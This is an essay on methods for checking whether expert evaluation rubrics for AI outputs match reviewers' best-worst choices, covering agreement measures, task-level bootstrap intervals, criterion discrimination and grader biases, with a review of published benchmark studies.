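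The tester should also record how long each choice takes. For *ProactBench* (2026), eight people compared pairs of chatbot answers. Six of them preferred the same version in at least 80% of pairs. Another preferred it in only 20%, but spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair, when careful reading would have taken at least a minute. The tester should set a minimum time before seeing any results, because otherwise they may look for faults only in the reviewers who disagree with the rubric.

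Finally, other people or an automated grader apply the rubric to the same outputs without knowing which ones the reviewers picked.

### Several reviewers for each set, and a separate scale for each task

Each task needs several reviewers, because four outputs make only one set and a single answer is too little to judge a rubric by. If four memos have latent qualities of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the maxdiff model implies that a reviewer will contradict even a perfect rubric about 16% of the time, by picking a "best" memo that is really worse than the "worst" one. Three independent reviewers would all contradict a perfect rubric only about once in 250 tasks, so if all three disagree with the rubric, the rubric is probably at fault. Several reviewers also let the tester measure how far they agree with each other.

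The choices within a task don't show how its outputs compare with those for another task. Suppose a rubric gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to the outputs for an easy task and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to those for a hard one, and the reviewers rank both sets in the same order as the rubric. The correlation between scores and ranks is perfect within each task, but it falls to 0.49 if the tester pools all eight outputs. The tester therefore has to compare scores with ranks within each task and then average the results, unless they use a method that calibrates judgements across tasks, as in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026).

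### What to measure

The main measure is the best-over-worst rate, the share of choices in which the rubric scores the chosen best above the chosen worst, counting ties as half. The table compares it with three stricter or more detailed measures. The last column applies to a rubric that puts the four memos described above in their true order, assuming reviewers follow the maxdiff model.

| Measure | What counts as a success | Random scores | True order |
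|---|---|---|---|
| Best-over-worst rate | Chosen best scores above chosen worst | 1/2 | 0.84 |
| Top match | Highest-scoring output is the chosen best | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Both ends | Highest is the chosen best and lowest is the chosen worst | 1/12 | 0.25 |
| Pair accuracy | Each of the five implied pairs is in the right order | 1/2 | 0.72 |

A best-worst choice among four outputs has 12 possible answers, so random scores match both the best and the worst choice one time in 12. If two outputs tie for the top score and one of them was chosen as best, the rubric should get half credit for matching the best choice.

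In this example, even a perfect rubric would score only 0.25 for matching both the best and worst choices, because the reviewers make mistakes. A score of 0.25 is three times the chance level, but it would look poor if reported without the chance level and the highest score the data allow.

The measures can also disagree. If a reviewer picks B as best and D as worst, and the rubric ranks the memos A, B, D, C, the rubric passes the best-over-worst comparison but fails the top match and gets only three of the five implied pairs right. The top match matters most when the rubric will be used to choose one answer out of four. The best-over-worst rate is more natural for a general check of the rubric because it uses the pair the reviewer was presumably surest about, though that also makes it a fairly easy test.

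The tester can also report results for best and worst choices separately, because a rubric that identifies the worst output well may be no use for identifying the best. Haider and colleagues found that the worst item seemed easier to identify than the best, though they attributed this to their data.

Rank correlation uses all four outputs. The tester ranks them by their counting scores from all the reviewers, correlates that ranking with the rubric's, and averages the correlations over tasks. Random scores give an average correlation of 0. The result for a single task means little, because random scores give a perfect correlation one time in 24 on average. With only one reviewer, the two middle outputs are tied, so a rubric that ranks all four without ties can't reach a correlation above 0.95.

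### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester has 20 tasks in charity finance, each with its own rubric and four memos. Three accountants judge every set, which gives 60 best-worst choices and, at three minutes a memo, takes 12 hours of their time. The rubric scores the chosen best above the chosen worst in 48 of the choices, ties them in 6 and reverses them in 6:

$$\frac{48 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 6}{60} = 0.85$$

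This is far above the chance level of 0.5, but chance is a low bar. Two other comparisons are more informative.

One measure is how well the accountants predict each other. A second accountant may have placed the first accountant's best and worst outputs in the same order, in the reverse order, or both in the unranked middle, which is a tie. A tie counts as half a match. Three accountants make three pairs, so 20 tasks give 60 comparisons. If 43 are in the same order, 10 are ties and 7 are reversed, the rate is $(43+5)/60$, or 0.80.

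The rubric, at 0.85, is good but has some room for improvement. A perfect rubric would agree with an accountant more often than a second accountant does, because the second accountant's answer contains random errors of its own. If the memos are evenly spaced in quality and the accountants follow the maxdiff model, an agreement rate of 0.80 between accountants implies that a perfect rubric would reach about 0.95. *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, uses a similar baseline for pairwise comparisons, reporting how far a model's agreement with experts falls short of the experts' agreement with each other.

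The other comparison is with a rule that always ranks the longer output higher. Suppose the output chosen as best is longer than the one chosen as worst in 45 of the 60 choices.

| Choices | Number | Rubric agrees | Tie | Rubric reverses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best is longer | 45 | 39 | 3 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Best is shorter | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| All | 60 | 48 | 6 | 6 | 0.85 |

The length rule scores 0.75, only 0.10 below the rubric. The most interesting choices are the 15 in which the accountants preferred the shorter memo. A rubric that merely rewarded length would get nearly all of these wrong. This one scores 0.70 on them, though 15 choices is a very small sample.

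### Why the interval must resample tasks

The rate of 0.85 comes from 20 tasks, and another 20 would give a different rate. A bootstrap estimates how much the rate would vary from one set of tasks to another. The tester draws 20 tasks at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the rate and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates form the 95% confidence interval.

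The obvious way to do it is to draw 60 choices from the 60, but this is wrong. The three choices for a task concern the same four memos and the same rubric scores. If the rubric overrates a memo, it will probably contradict all three accountants, and that is one fault rather than three. Suppose the invented results fall out like this:

| Tasks | Rubric agrees | Ties | Rubric reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
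| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The rubric's disagreements with the choices are all in five tasks. Resampling single choices gives an interval of about 0.77 to 0.93. Resampling 20 whole tasks, with each task's three choices kept together, gives a wider interval of about 0.71 to 0.97.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in ordinary AI benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. The correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one on one benchmark and about 3 times on another. Some software, such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, now handles this by resampling whole groups.

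Miller also separates uncertainty due to the choice of questions from noise in each answer, which helps in planning a test. In the invented data, the standard error is 0.067. Adding three more accountants on the same 20 tasks would reduce it only to about 0.066, whereas adding 20 more tasks with the original three accountants would reduce it to about 0.048. Either option requires 60 more choices. More reviewers help settle whether the rubric for one task is wrong, but once each task has a few reviewers, the precision of the average over many rubrics depends mostly on the number of tasks.

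Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small benchmarks with known true scores and checked how often different intervals contained them. With 100 independent questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. Standard intervals that allowed for grouped questions fell short too when there was little data. The problem is clearest when the rubric agrees with the reviewers on all 20 tasks, because every resample is then also perfect and the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. A simple Bayesian interval, which initially treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, would run from 0.84 to 1, which is much more believable for a test with 20 tasks.

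Resampling tasks doesn't account for the choice of reviewers either. The interval shows how the result might vary if the same three accountants judged new tasks, but three other accountants might have different tastes. Reporting each accountant's rate separately at least shows whether one of them differs sharply from the others.

The comparison with the length rule needs its own interval, calculated from the difference between the two rates on the same tasks. Even if all 60 choices were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.10 would run from −0.02 to 0.22, and grouping them by task would probably widen it. So despite the rubric's rate of 0.85, this test can't rule out that it does no better than the length rule.

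### Which criteria separate the best from the worst

A disappointing rate doesn't show which part of the rubric to fix. To find that part, the tester can calculate criterion discrimination, which is the share of chosen-best outputs that meet a criterion minus the share of chosen-worst outputs that do. Suppose three criteria appear in all 20 of the invented rubrics.

| Criterion | Weight | Met by best | Met by worst | Discrimination |
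|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the charity's own figures | +8 | 80% | 30% | +0.50 |
| Has a title and a date | +2 | 95% | 93% | +0.02 |
| Explains every financial term | +4 | 35% | 60% | −0.25 |

The criterion about the charity's figures is useful. The title criterion is idle because nearly every memo gets the points. The criterion about financial terms is reversed because it gives points to the memos the accountants liked least.

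A criterion with a negative weight should have negative discrimination. If 2% of the best memos and 20% of the worst quote an invented interest rate, the discrimination is −0.18, and the penalty applies more often to the worst memos, as intended.

Discrimination and weight together determine how far apart the scores are. If $d_i$ is the discrimination of criterion $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, and all tasks share the same criteria, the average gap in score between the chosen best and the chosen worst is

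$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Using the charity's figures puts the best memos ahead by an average of 4 points (8 × 0.50). Explaining the terms reduces that lead by 1 point (4 × 0.25). The title contributes only 0.04 points, so changing its weight would hardly affect the order.

Teachers have long used almost the same calculation to judge exam questions. They take the students with the highest and lowest marks on the whole exam, and subtract the share of the lower group who got the question right from the share of the upper group who did. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies a related measure to AI evaluation. It correlates models' scores on each of 30 test scenarios with their scores on the other 29, and marks five scenarios with correlations below 0.2 as candidates for removal.

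Exam analysis uses the exam's own marks to pick the upper group, so an exam that consistently tests the wrong thing can have excellent discrimination. In a best-worst test, by contrast, experts pick the best outputs without using the rubric, so a criterion can't score well merely by agreeing with the other criteria.

The figures are also rough. If the three accountants mostly agree, there are only about 20 independent observations, and the margin of error on each discrimination is nearly 0.3. The +0.50 is then clearly above zero, but the −0.25 could be chance. Before deleting a reversed criterion, the tester should read the accountants' reasons. The accountants may say that the explanations were padding, or that the trustees already know the terms. If they don't mention the explanations, the criterion may just be correlated with something else they disliked.

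The problem is worse for criteria that belong to a single task. If three accountants all pick memo B as best and D as worst, their choices provide only one comparison between a memo that meets the criterion and one that doesn't. Most criteria in expert rubrics belong to a single task. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that the 34 generic criteria HealthBench reuses across questions account for only 14.1% of its rubric entries. To test a task-specific criterion, a tester needs many more outputs for that task or has to group similar criteria, such as all those that require a specific number.

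Roy and colleagues use a similar calculation on pairwise choices to filter criteria automatically. They keep a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs to which it applies. They illustrate the need for this filter with length, which can distinguish many pairs of answers even though the longer answer is preferred only about half the time.

A filter like this can remove criteria that matter for safety. Suppose one memo in 200 advises the charity to do something illegal. A test with 80 memos then has a two-in-three chance of containing no such memo. In that case, a criterion that penalises illegal advice would have a discrimination of zero and look as useless as the one about the title. It should still be kept, because it is meant to catch a rare and serious failure that didn't occur in the test. The tester can check the criterion by adding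 a memo that gives illegal advice.

A separate check on coverage helps identify criteria worth keeping despite low discrimination. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), experts rate each criterion's relevance to each task objective from 0 to 3. Low discrimination is a poor reason to delete a criterion if deleting it would leave an important objective unmeasured.

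After revising a rubric, the tester needs to check it against new choices on new tasks. If a rubric has 20 worthless criteria, about ten will have positive discrimination by luck. Keeping only those will improve the rubric's agreement with the original choices, but the rubric will do no better than chance on new ones. If a rubric serves only one task, the tester needs new outputs instead of new tasks, and preferably new reviewers.

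### Telling a bad rubric from a bad grader

If an automated grader applied the rubric, a low rate could come from the grader's errors rather than from the rubric. To check this, people can apply the rubric to the same outputs and compare both sets of scores with the best-worst choices. These people should not be the reviewers who made the choices, because a reviewer who has just picked memo B as the best may score it generously on every line. The rates below are invented.

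| People apply the rubric | Grader applies the rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.84 | Both work |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | The grader misapplies a good rubric |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | The rubric is poor, if the reviewers agree with each other |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | The people were careless, or the grader rewards something outside the rubric |

In the legal study, both the lawyers and GPT-5.4 were worse at recovering the intended order when they used the rubrics than when they compared outputs. This suggests that the rubrics were more at fault than the grader. For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues checked only the grader, by comparing its scores with those of experts who used the same rubrics.

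*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often graders correctly judge whether an output meets a single criterion. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. Two groups of people independently decided whether each output met its criterion, agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and went back to the evidence to settle the rest. The paper scores graders by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on criteria that are met and their accuracy on criteria that are not, so guessing gives 50%.

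| Type of output | Average length | Best grader | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 94.5% |
| Records of coding work | 49,400 tokens | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% |

The best graders of spring 2026 were about as accurate as people. However, Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were too ambiguous to check, and a real rubric may still contain such criteria.

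Grader error matters most when outputs are close in quality. A LifeSciBench rubric has 25 criteria on average, so a grader with a 5% error rate would make more than one mistake per output on average. If the criteria have equal weight and the mistakes are random, an output that meets four more criteria than another will almost always score higher. If it meets only one more, the grader will rank the two in the wrong order about a fifth of the time and tie them about another fifth.

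Repeating the grading helps only with random mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote of three to five runs gave most of the benefit. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave matching verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so that model has little random noise to average out.

Taking a vote among different models is more promising. In Peng and colleagues' study, the mistakes of the three leading graders overlapped by an average of only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. Some graders accepted partial evidence, while others required things that were not in the criterion. The study also found that asking about four or five criteria at once made every tested model less accurate on coding, often by ten points or more, but made little difference for research reports.

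Checking criteria one by one doesn't necessarily give the best total score. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* tested five models on four benchmarks with expert grades and found that grading each criterion separately did consistently worse than simpler methods.

Mistakes that affect all outputs equally do little harm in a best-worst test. In *ResearchQA*, GPT-4.1 mini marked 26.0% of rubric items as completely covered, while experts marked 12.3%. If this over-marking applies equally to all four outputs, it raises every score and creates some ties, but it shouldn't reverse the order. Mistakes that favour one output over another do much more harm, and researchers have measured two sources of them.

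The order in which a prompt lists scores and criteria can affect the scores a model gives. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models rate texts on scales such as 1 to 5, and rotated the list of possible scores so that each score appeared equally often in every position. On a five-point scale, an unbiased grader would pick each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last score listed 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first. When a prompt listed several criteria together, their order also changed the scores, in one case by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

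These shifts are large enough to spoil a test. On tasks with four outputs, the highest-scoring output changed in 15% to 41% of cases when Xu and colleagues averaged over balanced orders instead of always using the same one. Telling a model to ignore the order didn't help. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and averaging over five gave 87%. Asking about one criterion at a time avoids the effect of criterion order. However, the bias in choosing a score also appeared on scales with only two options, so it may affect yes-or-no verdicts too.

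Graders also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming tasks on which a computer could check every criterion. Most of the 12 graders were more likely to mark a failed criterion as met if they had written the output. GPT-5 showed the largest bias and was about 20 times as likely to make this error on its own outputs as on those from unrelated models. Part of the difference arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but GPT-5 still favoured itself strongly in most groups of outputs that were similarly hard to grade.

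On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers nearly 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of other models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. For the smallest Gemma model, the difference was nearly 11 points. Criteria with negative weights were more vulnerable to this bias than those with positive weights. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were also more vulnerable. Using a panel of graders from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

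A bonus of 5 points could easily lift one memo above another. The safest grader is one from a company whose models wrote none of the outputs. If that is impossible, the tester can recalculate the best-over-worst rate without the choices that involve the grader's own outputs. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with rubrics by professionals, kept the bias across three models from different providers to 1% or less, which suggests that careful selection can greatly reduce this bias.

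## Published tests of rubrics against expert preferences

There seems to be no published best-worst test of an expert rubric, although one would need only a few outputs, a few reviewers and some arithmetic. A little-known one may exist, since companies don't have to publish their quality checks. For now, the evidence on how well rubrics match people's preferences comes from other formats. Benchmark makers have asked experts to approve rubrics, choose between pairs of outputs and rank outputs, and some have assumed that they already knew which output was better.

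### LifeSciBench and the comparison it left out

In LifeSciBench, OpenAI's life-science benchmark, 453 reviewers who had not written any of the tasks judged the tasks but did not compare answers. They said whether each task reflected real work, tested the right skills, rested on sound evidence and was a strong evaluation item overall. Between 96.5% and 98.3% agreed with each statement. The benchmark would have been well suited to a best-worst test, because Liu and colleagues also had expert rubrics and answers from five models to every task.

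According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), the question about skills was whether the task would "test and grade" the right ones, so the approval extends to the rubrics to some degree. The announcement and the preprint differ on one figure, the share who strongly agreed that the tasks were realistic (90.4% in one and 86.8% in the other), but both percentages are high.

One of the published examples shows what such approval can miss. It describes an antibody for Alzheimer's disease that worked in mice carrying human immune cells in their brains. The task is to assess whether the results are enough proof of concept, how strong the evidence is and what the mouse model's main limitations are. Ten of the rubric's 11 criteria, worth 67 of its 72 points, are about specific limitations of the mouse experiment. The other gives 5 points for concluding that the experiment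 isn't sufficient proof. No criterion gives credit for explaining what is convincing about the evidence, although assessing its strength is part of the task.

LifeSciBench requires 70% of the points to pass, so an answer that weighs both sides well but names only half of the limitations would fail. An answer that lists every limitation but reaches the wrong conclusion would score 93%. A reviewer could still honestly call this a strong task, because nobody asked the reviewers whether the rubric ranks real answers correctly.

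Liu and colleagues had experts score some answers with the rubrics to check the automated grader. The preprint lists the measures for this check, such as the correlation between the experts' scores and the grader's, but doesn't give the check's results.

OpenAI could add a best-worst test with little extra work. If each of the 453 reviewers had made one choice among four answers, 151 tasks could have had three choices each, provided that the reviewers' fields matched the tasks. The test would be most useful on tasks where the rubric scores differ from the overall ranking. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, had the best average score but the highest score on only 386 of the 750 tasks. On the rest, either another model's answer really was at least as good, or the rubric did not score the better answer higher.

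### Rankings of three answers in CoVal

Another OpenAI project comes closer to a best-worst test, although its judges were members of the public. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined which values lie behind people's preferences on contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 questions. For each question, they ranked four AI answers, then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

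After cleaning the data, the researchers had 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria, which they turned into two kinds of rubric. The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per question, even when some contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion requires the model to avoid religious commentary and another requires it to include the Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict and gives them equal weight.

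In the full version, a criterion that an answer meets contributes

$$\bar r_i \times n_i^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is its average rating and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it. The researchers add up these contributions and divide by the highest possible total. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it is worth 12 points. A criterion that someone wrote and rated at 10 is worth 10 points, because nobody else saw it. The fourth root gives popular criteria more weight without letting them overwhelm the others.

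To test the rubrics, the researchers chose 140 of the questions and recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each person ranked three answers to a question. One was the answer that the original participants had liked best, and the other two were a language model's revisions of it. For one revision, the model worked in up to three criteria from the rubric. For the other, it made general improvements without being given the rubric.

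These results come from rankings, and people might answer differently if asked only for the best and the worst. Anyone with the rankings could still calculate a best-over-worst rate. Hitzig and colleagues instead looked at all three pairs of answers and found that people preferred the answer with the higher rubric score a little over 60% of the time. This held for both versions of the rubric and for both new and returning participants. The result for new participants is reassuring because the returning participants had helped write the criteria.

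The rubrics did better against the crowd's combined ranking, with the full version putting 75% of pairs in the same order and the core version 76%. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, the lawyers' pooled comparisons also looked far more accurate than their single choices. A rubric can predict a group's preferences fairly well and still predict one person's poorly.

Even the 60% figure is slightly high, because it leaves out pairs the rubric scored equally, while the best-over-worst rate counts them as half right. Ties are hard to avoid with only four equally weighted criteria. If a rubric tied 30% of pairs and got 62% of the others right, counting ties as half right would lower its rate to 58%.

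How the researchers made the answers matters more, because a model had revised one of the three answers in each set to meet the rubric's criteria. This is a good test of whether people like answers that follow the criteria, especially as the other revision controls for general improvement, but a weaker test of whether the rubric can rank answers written without it. On the four original answers, the full rubrics matched the crowd's order for 61% of pairs and the core rubrics for 58%, even though the participants who ranked those answers had also supplied the criteria.

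Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the sets of answers differed. The original answers covered a wider range of rubric scores, which should have made them easier to sort. But a language model had written them to express different points of view, so people may have disagreed about them more. Still, 61% probably better indicates how well such rubrics would work on ordinary answers.

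### Experts who compared outputs in pairs

In *ResearchQA*, experts compared the answers but a language model wrote the rubrics. GPT-4.1 mini used survey articles from 75 academic fields to write research questions, and for each question it listed about eight things that a good answer should cover. Then 31 annotators, nearly all PhD students, read pairs of answers from two AI systems and either chose the better one or marked the pair as a tie or "both bad".

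The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. When asked directly which answer was better, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts 71% of the time. To see if the rubrics could help, the researchers asked the model this question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and gave an answer four points each time the model preferred it. An answer also earned up to four points for each rubric item, depending on how well it covered the item, and the answer with the higher total won.

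The rubrics raised the agreement to 74% and narrowed the gap between the model and the experts by about a quarter, from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points. They helped in seven of the eight fields in which the researchers had experts.

The 74% is the result for a mixture of the rubric and the model's own opinion. If the model prefers the same answer both times, that answer starts with an eight-point lead. The rubric can overturn this preference only if the other answer's rubric score is higher by more than the equivalent of two fully covered items. A best-worst test scores the outputs with the rubric alone, which might do better or worse than the mixture.

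The experts had also seen the rubrics, since they rated how well each answer covered every item. If they did this before choosing the better answer, the items may have influenced their choice, which would make the rubrics look more useful than they are. Collecting the choices first would easily avoid this.

A rubric that counts covered points also tends to favour longer answers. The researchers normally asked the systems for 250 words. When they removed this limit for Perplexity's research system, its average answer grew from 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage of the rubric items rose from 76% to 85%. A busy scientist might still prefer the shorter answers.

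*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics for literature reviews, which AI systems now write in many fields. A language model derived the criteria for each of ten disciplines from 100 published reviews in that discipline. The researchers then compared the ranking from the rubric scores with an Elo ranking from experts' judgements. Elo ratings turn the results of many head-to-head contests into one number for each competitor.

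The main results concern the reviews' outlines. The table shows how well different ways of scoring computer science outlines matched the ranking by seven experts in that field.

| How the language model scored the outlines | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | −0.13 | 43.9% |
| Overall impression, with a prompt about the discipline | 0.69 | 75.0% |
| General aspects of quality, equally weighted | 0.70 | 77.3% |
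| Rubric for the discipline, equally weighted | 0.77 | 80.2% |
| Rubric for the discipline, with fitted weights | 0.77 | 81.0% |

Without guidance, the model's scores were useless. A prompt about the discipline fixed most of the problem. The detailed rubric added a further gain, from 0.69 to 0.77, which is small for a study with seven experts. The weighted rubrics did better still with 22 experts from the other nine disciplines, with a correlation of 0.90 and 83.2% of pairs in the same order. Some of the experts were colleagues who volunteered through the researchers' professional networks, so they were less independent than strangers.

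These are the most impressive figures from any of the tests with experts, but they are for outlines, which are just lists of section titles. Guo and colleagues report that the scores matched the experts' judgements much less well for the text of the reviews. They attribute this partly to the experts, who didn't agree much about what makes a long text good and sometimes relied on superficial features of its structure. A memo is more like the text of a review than its outline, so the outline results are a poor guide to how well a rubric would do on memos.

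Rubrics also helped with search results. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) describes rubrics for Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant. Annotators chose the better of two sets of results for each of 2,000 searches. A model's scores matched their choices 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. The annotators judged usefulness, timeliness and authority, which the rubrics were presumably meant to cover too, and this overlap may explain some of the gain. The paper doesn't describe the annotators as experts.

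The researchers then removed one part of the rubrics at a time. Agreement fell by 6.5 points without the negative criteria and by 5 points without the detailed sub-criteria. Giving every criterion the same weight lowered agreement by only 0.3 points. SurveyLens and CoVal also suggest that weights matter little. In SurveyLens, fitted weights raised the share of pairs in the right order by less than one point, and in CoVal, four equally weighted criteria did as well as 15 with elaborate weights.

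People who write rubrics may be spending too much effort on weights. If most good outputs meet most of the criteria, changing a weight from 5 to 8 will rarely change which output scores highest. But none of these studies used weights set by experts. SurveyLens, for example, took its weights from the preferences of a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. A specialist who gives one criterion ten points because everything else depends on it may be adding information that these methods lack.

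### Comparisons for the order and criteria for the scale

All of these studies treat preferences as the standard and test whether a rubric can match them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* instead combines preferences with rubrics, because choices among one task's outputs don't show how those outputs compare with another task's.

The researchers had a language model compare the search results for each query in groups of ten, then used a statistical model to turn its judgements into a score $u$ for each document. These scores rank the documents for one query, but their zero point and unit can differ between queries. The language model also checked every document against five yes-or-no criteria, from "is on the right topic" to "treats the topic in depth". Because the criteria are the same for every query, they can link the scales of different queries.

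The method for linking them is item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams if the exams share some questions. Here, the documents are the students and the criteria are the shared questions. For each query, the researchers look for a stretch $\tau$ and a shift $\alpha$ such that the new score

$$\theta = \tau u + \alpha$$

predicts which criteria a document passes:

$$P(\text{passes criterion } c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_c(\theta-\beta_c)}}$$

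The difficulty $\beta_c$ is the score at which a document has an even chance of passing the criterion, and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply the criterion separates better documents from worse ones. In one collection, the criterion "directly answers the question" had a difficulty of 0.71, so a document with that score had a 50% chance of passing it. The same document had a 98% chance of being on topic, but only a 9% chance of treating the topic in depth. Since $\tau$ is always positive, the new scores never change the order of documents within a query.

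To check the results, the researchers had 46 paid annotators with degrees in the relevant subjects grade documents from 0 to 4 without seeing any scores. They took the top five documents from each of two search systems and used each annotator's grades to infer which list that annotator preferred, rather than asking for a direct choice. Three annotators reviewed each of 311 pairs of lists, for a total of 933 reviews.

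Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and the annotators' average grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The researchers also used the new scores to judge which search system had done better, and compared these judgments with those based on the benchmarks' existing labels. In 185 cases, exactly one of the two methods agreed with the annotators. The new method was the one that agreed in 72% of these cases, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

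The annotators' questions were designed to resemble the five criteria, which helps the method somewhat. The researchers also wrote one short rubric for all queries, so the study doesn't test expert-written rubrics. It does offer a way to extend a best-worst test. Accountants' choices could rank the memos within each task, and a few criteria shared by all tasks could show whether the best memo for one task was better than the best for another. Most criteria in expert rubrics apply to only one task, so the tester would have to add some general ones. Nobody has yet tried this with best-worst choices or with long documents.

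The study also found that large differences in score predicted the annotators' preferences better than small ones. When two lists' new scores differed by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the annotators preferred the higher-scoring list 97% of the time. When the difference was below 0.02, they preferred it only 47% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues found the same pattern, with small differences in rubric score predicting people's preferences only slightly better than chance.

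It would therefore make sense to treat nearly equal rubric scores as ties. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) suggests setting the cut-off for a tie so that the scores tie as often as the human judges do. Reviewers can't declare ties in a best-worst test, so the tester would need to choose the cut-off another way, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Tests that assume the better output

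Expert comparisons cost money, so some researchers instead use outputs whose quality ranking they think they know. *FinProBench* has a real document by a finance professional for each of 20 tasks. It uses language models rather than experts to check whether its rubrics distinguish these documents from weaker versions.

The detailed rubric for each task comes partly from the professional's own document, which makes that document the model answer. The paper calls a human win under such a rubric "close to tautological" and doesn't count it as evidence that the rubric works.

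The main results therefore use more general rubrics, which a language model derived from other documents of the same type. Four language models applied these rubrics to the professionals' documents and to the work of three AI agents.

| Who did the work | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 | 8 |
| Codex | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 | 3 |
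| Qoder | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 | 7 |

The professionals came first, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. Either the agents have nearly caught up, as the scores suggest, or the professionals' work is much better and the rubrics don't capture the difference. The scores fit both explanations, and the developers acknowledge that no independent practitioners checked them.

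Even the general rubrics may slightly favour the professionals. They reward features that most human-written documents of the same type share, and the professionals led on structure, compliance and presentation. Qoder led on depth of analysis and on disclosing risks, which an experienced analyst might care about more. If so, the rubrics reward the form of a good report more than its substance. Asking analysts to pick the best and worst of the four versions of each document, without telling them who produced each one, would do much to settle this.

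For some tasks, a computer can check the result, which gives a firmer standard than who wrote the output. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), AI agents analysed biological data, and four language models used rubrics to score the record of each agent's work. Over 692 attempts, the correlation between the rubric scores and the checkable results was only 0.36. Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the best models on the checkable results, but its average rubric score was 46.5%. The researchers list brittle rubrics as one possible reason.

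A good rubric can still correlate weakly with results, because an agent can work carefully and get the wrong number, and the rubric may give credit for the careful work. Few attempts fully succeeded, which also makes a high correlation harder to reach. Most tasks that need an expert rubric need one because they have no checkable result.

### Whether to blame HealthBench's rubrics or its physicians

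HealthBench's rubrics scored physicians' answers above deliberately bad ones only about 60% of the time, which is the best-known case of supposedly good outputs scoring badly. Skalnes and colleagues doubt the quality of the physicians' answers, but there are two other possible explanations.

The physicians' answers could easily be poor. A busy doctor might write three correct sentences and leave out a warning that the rubric's author reasonably wanted. The low score would then count in the rubric's favor, and the physicians' answers should not serve as the "known good" output in a test of this kind.

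The rubrics could be at fault instead. If an answer written to fit the rubric for an unrelated question scores as high as a doctor's sensible reply, the rubric used to score them may reward things that almost any fluent answer contains, or omit what makes the doctor's reply useful.

The bad answers may also not have been very bad. Skalnes and colleagues report that this way of spoiling answers works less well with large models, which may still produce a helpful answer. They also count ties as failures, so the 60% makes the rubrics look worse than the best-over-worst rate would. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, for example, counting each tie as half a success would raise the figure to 70%.

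For now, the finding is a good reason to stop assuming that physicians' answers are better, but only a weak reason to distrust the rubrics. A best-worst test could distinguish between the explanations. Other physicians who had not seen the rubric would read the physician's answer, the bad answer and two answers from current models.

If raters usually picked the bad answer as worst and the physician's as best, but the rubric scored the two about equally, the rubric would be at fault. If they often picked the physician's answer as worst, the rubric's low score for it would be justified. If they picked the two as worst about equally often, the bad answer would not be bad enough for the comparison to be very informative.

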